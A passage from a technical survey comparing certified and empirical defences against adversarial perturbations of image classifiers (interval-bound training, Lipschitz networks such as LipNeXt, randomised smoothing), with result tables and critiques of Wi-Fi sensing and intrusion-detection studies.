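| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, CC-Dist has the best certified accuracy, 64.60%, with 81.55% clean accuracy. At 8/255, SortNet has the best certified accuracy, 40.39%, with 54.84% clean accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) increased SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78% by also training on generated images.

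Melis and colleagues may already have beaten the 2/255 record. They match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features, and claim state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks for ReLU networks. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. De Palma tuned the settings on the test images, as earlier researchers had done, so the accuracies are probably slightly too high for new images, even though each certificate is sound.

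SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist improved on plain IBP's certified accuracy by seven or eight points at 2/255, but by less than one at 8/255. Better verifiers would hardly help at 8/255. Over six training runs, CC-Dist averaged 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.05% certified accuracy, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. Certified accuracy is therefore low because the network is fragile, not because the proof is loose. CC-Dist's teacher, which has the same seven-layer architecture, had 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% under AutoAttack. Making the network verifiable lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by about five.

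### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

SortNet's architecture guarantees, without using intervals, that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input value, so the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is at most 1.

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. The score x₁ − x₂ has Lipschitz constant √2 in the ℓ2 norm. At (0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.4, so an attacker needs a change of length at least 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28 to bring the score to zero.

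With several classes, let M be the top class's lead over the runner-up, and let L bound the change in the whole vector of scores. One score can fall while another rises, so their difference changes by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The label is therefore safe for every change δ shorter than

M / (√2 · L).

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, stress that this radius takes only one forward pass. The scores provide M, and L is the same for every image. The radius also does not depend on the true label, so a deployed network could return it with each prediction. (Like any such certificate, it proves that the prediction is stable, and the prediction may still be wrong.)

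A tight L is hard to find. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for the network, but usually a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

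Orthogonal layers avoid this because an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does. A stack of these layers has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants. The 45-degree rotations that doubled IBP's intervals every two layers therefore cause no looseness in the ℓ2 bound. *Orthogonium* (2026) describes a library of 1-Lipschitz layers that includes ready-made orthogonal layers for PyTorch, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same product bound for networks that label every pixel of an image.

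Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a layer orthogonal during training:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights towards orthogonality but never quite gets them there, so the bound of 1 is only approximate.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal. Training has to compute the formula and its gradient at every step.
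- The optimiser can move the matrix itself, using only updates that preserve orthogonality.

A small L does not guarantee a large certified radius, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides both L and M by 1,000 and leaves the radius unchanged. Training must therefore increase the lead M while the architecture holds L fixed. A common loss is max(0, √2 · L · ε − M), where M is measured for the true class. This loss is zero once the network is certified at radius ε. Unlike the soft gradient penalties, the architecture limits the slope at every input, including those that look nothing like the training images.

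This rules out standard transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other. The same change can therefore have a larger effect when the input is larger, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

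### LipNeXt

Until recently, most certified Lipschitz networks had fewer than about 100 million parameters, and making them larger brought little improvement. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) redesigned both the training and the architecture to reach two billion parameters.

They let the optimiser move each orthogonal matrix X directly. Each update is

X ← X · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A.

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and X stays orthogonal. The exact exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small. When the norm of A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 instead. Multiplying this by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so one update stretches a vector by less than one part in a million. These errors never shrink a vector, so they would build up over many updates. The optimiser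 therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch.

The network also needs to combine information from different parts of the image. Convolutions do this in most networks, but they are awkward to keep orthogonal. LipNeXt simply shifts some of its channels (the separate maps of features that each layer computes) by one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the only choice for a convolution that handles each channel separately, wraps around at the image's edges and preserves length. (Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails when the kernel covers the whole image, but it holds for kernels less than half as wide as the image.)

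One block of LipNeXt works as follows:

1. Add a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell where in the image a feature is.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shift a quarter of them, and multiply by Rᵀ. R mixes the channels before the shift, so different blocks can shift different combinations.
3. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
4. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest alone.

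The absolute value can bring two points closer together but never move them further apart. Every step therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. Without shifting, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%.

The radius 36/255, or about 0.14, is the length of a 36-level change to a single colour value. Accuracies in the table are percentages. All the CIFAR-10 networks listed used images generated by a diffusion model. BRONet is an earlier Lipschitz network.

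| Dataset and network | Parameters | Clean | Certified radius | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 36/255 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2 | 36/255 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 36/255 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 36/255 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 36/255 | 41.2 |
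| ImageNet, LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 1 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 1 | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet results for LipNeXt come from separate networks trained for different radii. A defender who wants LipNeXt's certificate at radius 1 has to accept 41.0% clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, larger networks improved certified accuracy only when trained with the extra images. Without them, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, the same overfitting that affects adversarial training. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on a robust boundary instead of a few hard photographs.

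Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by 3 points on ImageNet at radius 36/255. Their comparison leaves out the BRONet trained with generated images, which is only half a point behind and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it may still improve. Its gain at radius 1 is much clearer, at 8 points. LipNeXt is also efficient to train. One epoch took 8.9 minutes for a billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet on the same eight graphics processors.

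At the largest ℓ2 radius tested on CIFAR-10, 108/255, the 512-million-parameter network certifies 55.8% of images. This radius covers all ℓ∞ changes up to about 1.9/255. CC-Dist certifies 64.6% at a slightly larger ℓ∞ budget, 2/255, with a much smaller network. Interval bounds therefore still work better for small ℓ∞ budgets, even though Lipschitz networks have become far larger.

### Certainty and cost compared with smoothing

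The table compares randomised smoothing with the deterministic ways of certifying a CIFAR-10 image. The times come from different graphics cards, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Guarantee | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Certain | About two forward passes |
| Branch and bound on CC-Dist, 2/255 | Certain | 11 seconds on average |
| Lipschitz network | Certain | One forward pass |
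| Randomised smoothing | At most a 0.1% chance of error | 100,000 forward passes, or 15 seconds |

Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes 10,000 passes with a Lipschitz network and a billion with smoothing. Hu and colleagues consider the computation smoothing requires prohibitive. They also argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower rate would need many more noisy copies.

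The objection about computation is much stronger than the one about errors. In the earlier smoothing example, 90,000 of 100,000 copies got the same label, which gave a radius of 0.632 at σ = 0.5. Lowering the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only to about 0.628 with the same number of copies. The defender can therefore make the error probability negligible with almost no loss of radius, but still has to run the noisy passes.

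The guarantee is also not fully certain in practice, because the Lipschitz theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this gap. Rounding errors could matter for LipNeXt, which trains in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant decimal digits. A 32-block LipNeXt multiplies by about 96 orthogonal matrices in sequence. If each one stretched its input by 0.1%, the bound for the whole network would be 1.10 instead of 1, and every certified radius would be about 10% too large. A defender can guard against this by measuring the final matrices in high precision and allowing a margin for rounding.

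### Smoothing's lead on ImageNet

Smoothing certifies far more images on ImageNet than LipNeXt does. At radius 1, the original 2019 method of Cohen and colleagues certified 37% with 57% clean accuracy, using a network with roughly 1% of LipNeXt's parameters, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with 41.0% clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5, so their method would certify at least that many at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. They tested only 500 images, but the sampling error of about two points is too small to reverse either result.

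Later smoothing methods are further ahead. With diffusion denoising, Carlini et al. certified 71% of images at radius 0.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a certificate that is 9 to 12 times faster than such diffusion methods. It certifies fewer images than they do, but is more accurate on ImageNet than its other competitors. Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10 at larger radii. The better of the two denoising methods that Hong and colleagues compared certifies 66% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42.

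Smoothing probably has this advantage because it places no restriction on the base classifier, which can be a large pretrained transformer. A Lipschitz network has to be built and trained from scratch, without standard attention, and its Lipschitz bound must hold for every possible input. Scaling up may help, but slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by 1.3 points. At that rate, matching even the 2019 smoothing result would take more than ten further doublings.

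## The families measured in the same experiments

Most comparisons between families, including the one that puts smoothing ahead on ImageNet, use figures from separate papers with different networks, budgets and test images. A few studies have tested two families under the same protocol.

### Adversarial training and noise under two norms

Araujo and colleagues trained one architecture, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with several defences and attacked each version with 20-step PGD. For the noisy networks, they averaged the attack's gradients over the noise. The perturbation budgets were 0.031 in ℓ∞ (about 8/255) and 0.83 in ℓ2, which give balls of similar volume. Accuracies are in percent.

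| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 85 | 43 | 37 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 85 | 37 | 52 |
| Adversarial training, norm picked at random | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| Gaussian noise on the input | 79 | 23 | 34 |
| Uniform noise on the input | 87 | 22 | 36 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training and Gaussian noise | 74 | 35 | 43 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training and uniform noise | 80 | 40 | 39 |

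Noise alone gives less robustness than adversarial training against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Even against ℓ2 attacks, where noise should have an advantage in theory, it does no better than a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

That network's 37% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that ℓ∞ training leaves ℓ2 robustness "almost null". The training does change the ℓ2 attack, though. The largest change the attack made to any colour value averaged 19 levels on the undefended network and 51 on the ℓ∞-trained one. The total length of the change was the same on both, so the attack had concentrated it on fewer values on the trained network.

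Adding noise to ℓ∞ adversarial training raises accuracy by 2 to 6 points under ℓ2 attacks and lowers it by 3 to 8 points under ℓ∞ attacks. For a defender who cares about ℓ2 attacks, training against them is better, giving 52% accuracy under those attacks and higher clean accuracy. Training against both norms is also possible, but it took up to two days instead of one on four V100 graphics cards.

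Araujo and colleagues also combined noise with ℓ2 adversarial training. Five of the six resulting accuracies are identical to those for noise alone, and the sixth differs by one point. Adversarial training should change a network far more than that, so these figures may be a mistake.

### Adversarial training and smoothing on Wi-Fi signals

A person moving through a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel between antennas, and a neural network can learn to recognise the activity or the person from these changes. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) compared adversarial training with randomised smoothing on this task, using five architectures and recordings from a laboratory and from homes and offices. The ℓ2 attack ran for 200 steps with 10 restarts and could change a recording by up to 32% of its ℓ2 norm. The table gives average percentages over the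 five architectures.

| Task and setting | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, robust | Smoothing, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 95.2 | 36.3 | 93.7 | 28.6 | 82.1 |
| Activity, homes and offices | 84.4 | 9.0 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 39.1 |
| Identity, laboratory | 95.8 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 82.5 |
| Identity, homes and offices | 97.6 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 86.1 |

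Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing gives the strongest overall security, but their results vary too much to rank the two defences. For activity in the laboratory, the robust accuracies have standard deviations of about 41 points across architectures. They also trained both at a perturbation level of about 10% of the signal's length, less than a third of what the attacker could use.

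In both activity rows, certified accuracy is higher than robust accuracy. That is impossible for one classifier and one budget, so the two columns must measure different things. The certified radius is a fixed L2 distance that averages at most 0.59, while the attack's budget scales with the signal's norm. A laboratory recording has 85,500 values. If they have unit variance, as the paper's normalisation implies, the recording has an L2 norm of about 290 and the attack's budget is about 90. The average certified radius would then be less than 1% of that budget.

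The identity results have a different problem, since robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy in all four comparisons. The attacker was trying to make the network name a specific wrong person, so the attack probably counted as a failure if the network named a different wrong person.

The attack on identity also seems to have been weak. In tests of undefended networks on the home and office data, it succeeded 2.2% of the time on average when it could use the whole budget. When Gopalakrishnan and Hailes restricted it to physically plausible signals within the same budget, it succeeded 5.4% of the time. The unrestricted attack could have used any of those signals, so it must have failed to find some that worked.

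### One architecture trained for attack and for proof

Melis and colleagues provide a much cleaner comparison. They adversarially trained a seven-layer network as a teacher, then trained a student with the same architecture for certification. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x̂) + α · (IBP loss).

Here x̂ is an adversarial version of x made to fool the student, and KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The student learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while the IBP loss keeps the bounds tight. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the figures are percentages.

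| Dataset and budget | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

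On CIFAR-10, making the network's robustness provable lowers robust accuracy by four or five points and clean accuracy by many more. On MNIST at the larger budget, the student is slightly more robust than its teacher. The two certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are slightly higher than those of CC-Dist, though SortNet still has the highest at 8/255.

The student has to be trained on attacked images to acquire the teacher's robustness. When Melis and colleagues dropped the IBP loss and matched the two networks on clean images only, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%. Matching them on attacked images gave 41.64%.

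The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With only ten images, the true rate could be as high as 26%, but De Palma's test on a similar network certified only 1.2% of 500 images at 2/255.

Certified training can also help against attacks when nobody needs the proof. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, noticed that adversarial training with more attack steps produces networks with a lower IBP loss. They therefore tried lowering that loss directly, while using only single-step attacks. Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

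(adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

This prevented catastrophic overfitting in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, even at a budget of 24/255. At that budget, certified training with single-step attacks gave more robustness under AutoAttack than 5-step adversarial training and took less time. On a shallower network with longer training, plain IBP beat 10-step adversarial training at large budgets.

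A simpler penalty called ForwAbs also prevented the collapse. It starts with the width of the input box, multiplies it by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, and penalises the total width at the output. This takes one extra forward pass, compared with about two for IBP.

These gains depend on tuning α for robustness under attack. When De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP for tight bounds instead, IBP certified almost 20% of images at 8/255, but accuracy under PGD fell well below that of single-step adversarial training alone.

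De Palma and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which certified training beat PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the opposite of what Melis and colleagues found. The strength of the adversarially trained baseline may explain the disagreement, since the teacher's 42% is high for such a small network.

### Loose bounds and missed attacks

For the student at 8/255, the gap between robust and certified accuracy is 0.85 points. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.85% of images, and at least 97.7% of the images still classified correctly under attack were truly robust. That minimum is 95% at 2/255 and 91% on TinyImageNet. Few other experiments check AutoAttack against a proof this directly.

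The CIFAR-10 teacher's gap at 2/255 is probably about 70 points. If AutoAttack is nearly as reliable on the teacher as on the student, almost all of that gap comes from loose bounds. This may not hold, because training for tight bounds may also make a network easier to attack. But years of stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few points, which suggests that AutoAttack does not miss much on them either.

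Two students of the same teacher support this view. In a re-test by Melis and colleagues at 2/255, AD-CERT kept 68.38% under AutoAttack and certified 65.20%, while CC-Dist kept 69.97% and certified 59.80%. It seems unlikely that AutoAttack missed three times as many images on the second network, so the wider gap is probably the verifier's failure. (CC-Dist certified 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped it.)

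The weight α controls the size of the gap. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network became more robust while its bounds stayed tight enough to prove it, but it then collapsed.

Researchers could measure loose bounds and missed attacks separately by reporting the number of images on which the verifier timed out and the number on which it found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

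In randomised smoothing, the worst-case bound and the limited number of noisy copies both widen the gap.

### A small case from intrusion detection

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) measured a smoothed classifier both ways. The classifier turns a record of network traffic into text and uses a fine-tuned language model to identify whether the record is an attack and, if so, what kind. The smoothing uses 200 noisy copies of each record, adding noise with σ = 0.25 only to features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes.

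Li reports "empirical robustness" of 91.4% and 98.4% on two datasets at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and certified accuracies of 67.5% and 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. The gaps of 24 and 17 points are hard to interpret because empirical robustness counts only records that were classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all records. The norms also differ. With 14 or 25 controllable features, an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 can have an ℓ2 length of 0.19 or 0.25, which is well outside the certified radius.

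The table corrects for both and gives values in percent. The third row is the product of the first two, and is approximate because the accuracies without attack come from a separate run with a larger number of noisy copies.

| Measure | CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under attack, among records correct at first | 91.4 | 98.4 |
| Smoothed accuracy without attack | 79 | 88 |
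| Correct under attack, among all records | about 72 | about 87 |
| Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.05 | 67.5 | 81.7 |
| Certified for the whole ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 | 55.0 | 65.0 |

Using the same denominator shrinks both gaps to about five points. Using the same budget widens them again, to about 17 and 22.

Li attributes the gap to having only 200 copies, but raising the number to 1,000 added only 0.6 and 4.1 points to certified accuracy at radius 0.05. A more likely cause is the attack, which transferred perturbations from a decision-tree model instead of attacking the smoothed classifier. On HIKARI-2021 it succeeded on 1.6% of records at a budget of 0.05 and on none at 0.15, even though any perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The worst-case assumption in the smoothing bound may explain part of the remaining gap. Each percentage also has a standard error of up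 to about four points, because it is based on only 160 or 120 records.

The certificate could not have covered the attack at the larger budget. That would require radii of 0.56 and 0.75, but 200 copies certify a radius of only 0.46 even when they all agree.

### The families side by side

The table lists the best figures for CIFAR-10. Robust and certified accuracies are percentages at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless the cell gives another budget. A dagger marks a figure that cannot be compared with the rest of its column because its dataset, norm, budget or baseline differs, or because the attack was incomplete.

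| Family | Norm where it works best | Clean accuracy lost | Best robust accuracy | Best certified accuracy | Training cost | Inference cost | Known way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in inputs, weights or activations | ℓ2 | 7 to 15 points | 30; 62† with adversarial training and a filter | None | About the same as ordinary training | One pass, or one per vote | Attackers average gradients over the noise |
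| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 | Loss unknown; 77% remains at σ = 0.25† | At least 25, from the certificate | 25; 66† at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Ordinary training on noisy images, or several times more with SmoothAdv | 100 passes for a label, 100,000 for a certificate | The ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images grow |
| Diffusion purification | Unclear | Loss unknown; 89% to 90% remains† | 47 on a single pass | None | None for the classifier, but needs a diffusion model | About 190 times a plain pass | Accurate gradients and repeated submission |
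| Adversarial training | The norm used in training | About 8 points | 74 | Near 0 | About 9 times ordinary training | One pass | Larger budgets and other norms |
| Gradient regularisation | The norm the penalty targets, at small budgets | 6 points† on ImageNet at 4/255 | 41, or 53 with a search for non-linearity | None | About 2.5 times ordinary training | One pass | The loss curves away from the training image |
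| Interval-based certified training | ℓ∞ | 20 points† compared with adversarial training | 37 | 36; 65† at 2/255 | Adversarial training plus about two forward passes | One pass for a label, 11 seconds† for a certificate at 2/255 | Clean accuracy falls steeply at larger budgets |
| Lipschitz networks | The norm built into the architecture | Loss unknown; about 55% remains† | At least 42, from the certificate | 42; 82† at ℓ2 radius 36/255 | No matched figure† | One pass, certificate included | No standard attention, and weak results on ImageNet |

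Even the unmarked figures come from networks of different sizes. The 74% for adversarial training required 300 million generated images, while the best network trained without extra images among RobustBench's entries up to 2020 reached 57%. The most useful experiment comparing gradient penalties with adversarial training used ImageNet at 4/255, where the penalty came within five points of 3-step adversarial training.

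Combining adversarial training with other defences has had mixed results. It improves both smoothing and interval-based certification, because in each case the proof still applies to the finished classifier. Adding randomness to an adversarially trained network usually makes it less robust under a strong attack, as happened with ME-Net, random transformations and diffusion purification.

### Whether small norm balls matter in practice

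Chistyakova and Pautov argue for certificates because a defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. They also expect regulation such as the EU AI Act to lead to robustness standards that developers will have to show their systems meet. But they doubt developers will choose certified defences, which could slow down a medical diagnosis system or make a harmful-content filter less accurate on ordinary inputs.

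Their own proposal is to prove that a model is not robust, using an attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. That guarantee cannot hold for an input with a valid certificate at the same perturbation budget, since no adversarial example exists there. The guarantee's assumptions must therefore exclude such inputs, and a failed search would certify robustness only if someone could check that those assumptions held.

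A more basic objection is that real attackers do not stay inside a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues argue for norm budgets on the grounds that a defence that fails inside the ball is likely to fail outside it too. This justifies using norm balls to expose weak defences, but it does not justify relying on a certificate, which requires inferring safety in practice from safety inside the ball.

The ball can also be too large. In the Wi-Fi experiments, physical constraints cut the average success of white-box attacks on activity recognition in homes and offices from 75.4% to 19.3%. An attacker therefore probably could not transmit many of the perturbations in the ball, but a certificate for the whole ball still has to cover them.

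Li certifies only the features that the attacker controls. This makes the certificate more relevant to the threat, but does not reliably make it easier to obtain. On one dataset, certified accuracy with LLaMA3-8B was 76%, compared with 57% for a network trained and certified with noise on every feature. On HIKARI-2021, the corresponding figures were 82% and 99%, even though the certificate for every feature covers more kinds of change.

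For images, the choice depends on whether the defender needs evidence of robustness or a guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 (two colour levels), the adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues has 89% clean accuracy and classifies 72% of images correctly under AutoAttack. It does better than the certified student on both measures, so the student is the better choice only if the defender needs proof of robustness, which it provides for 65% of the test images.
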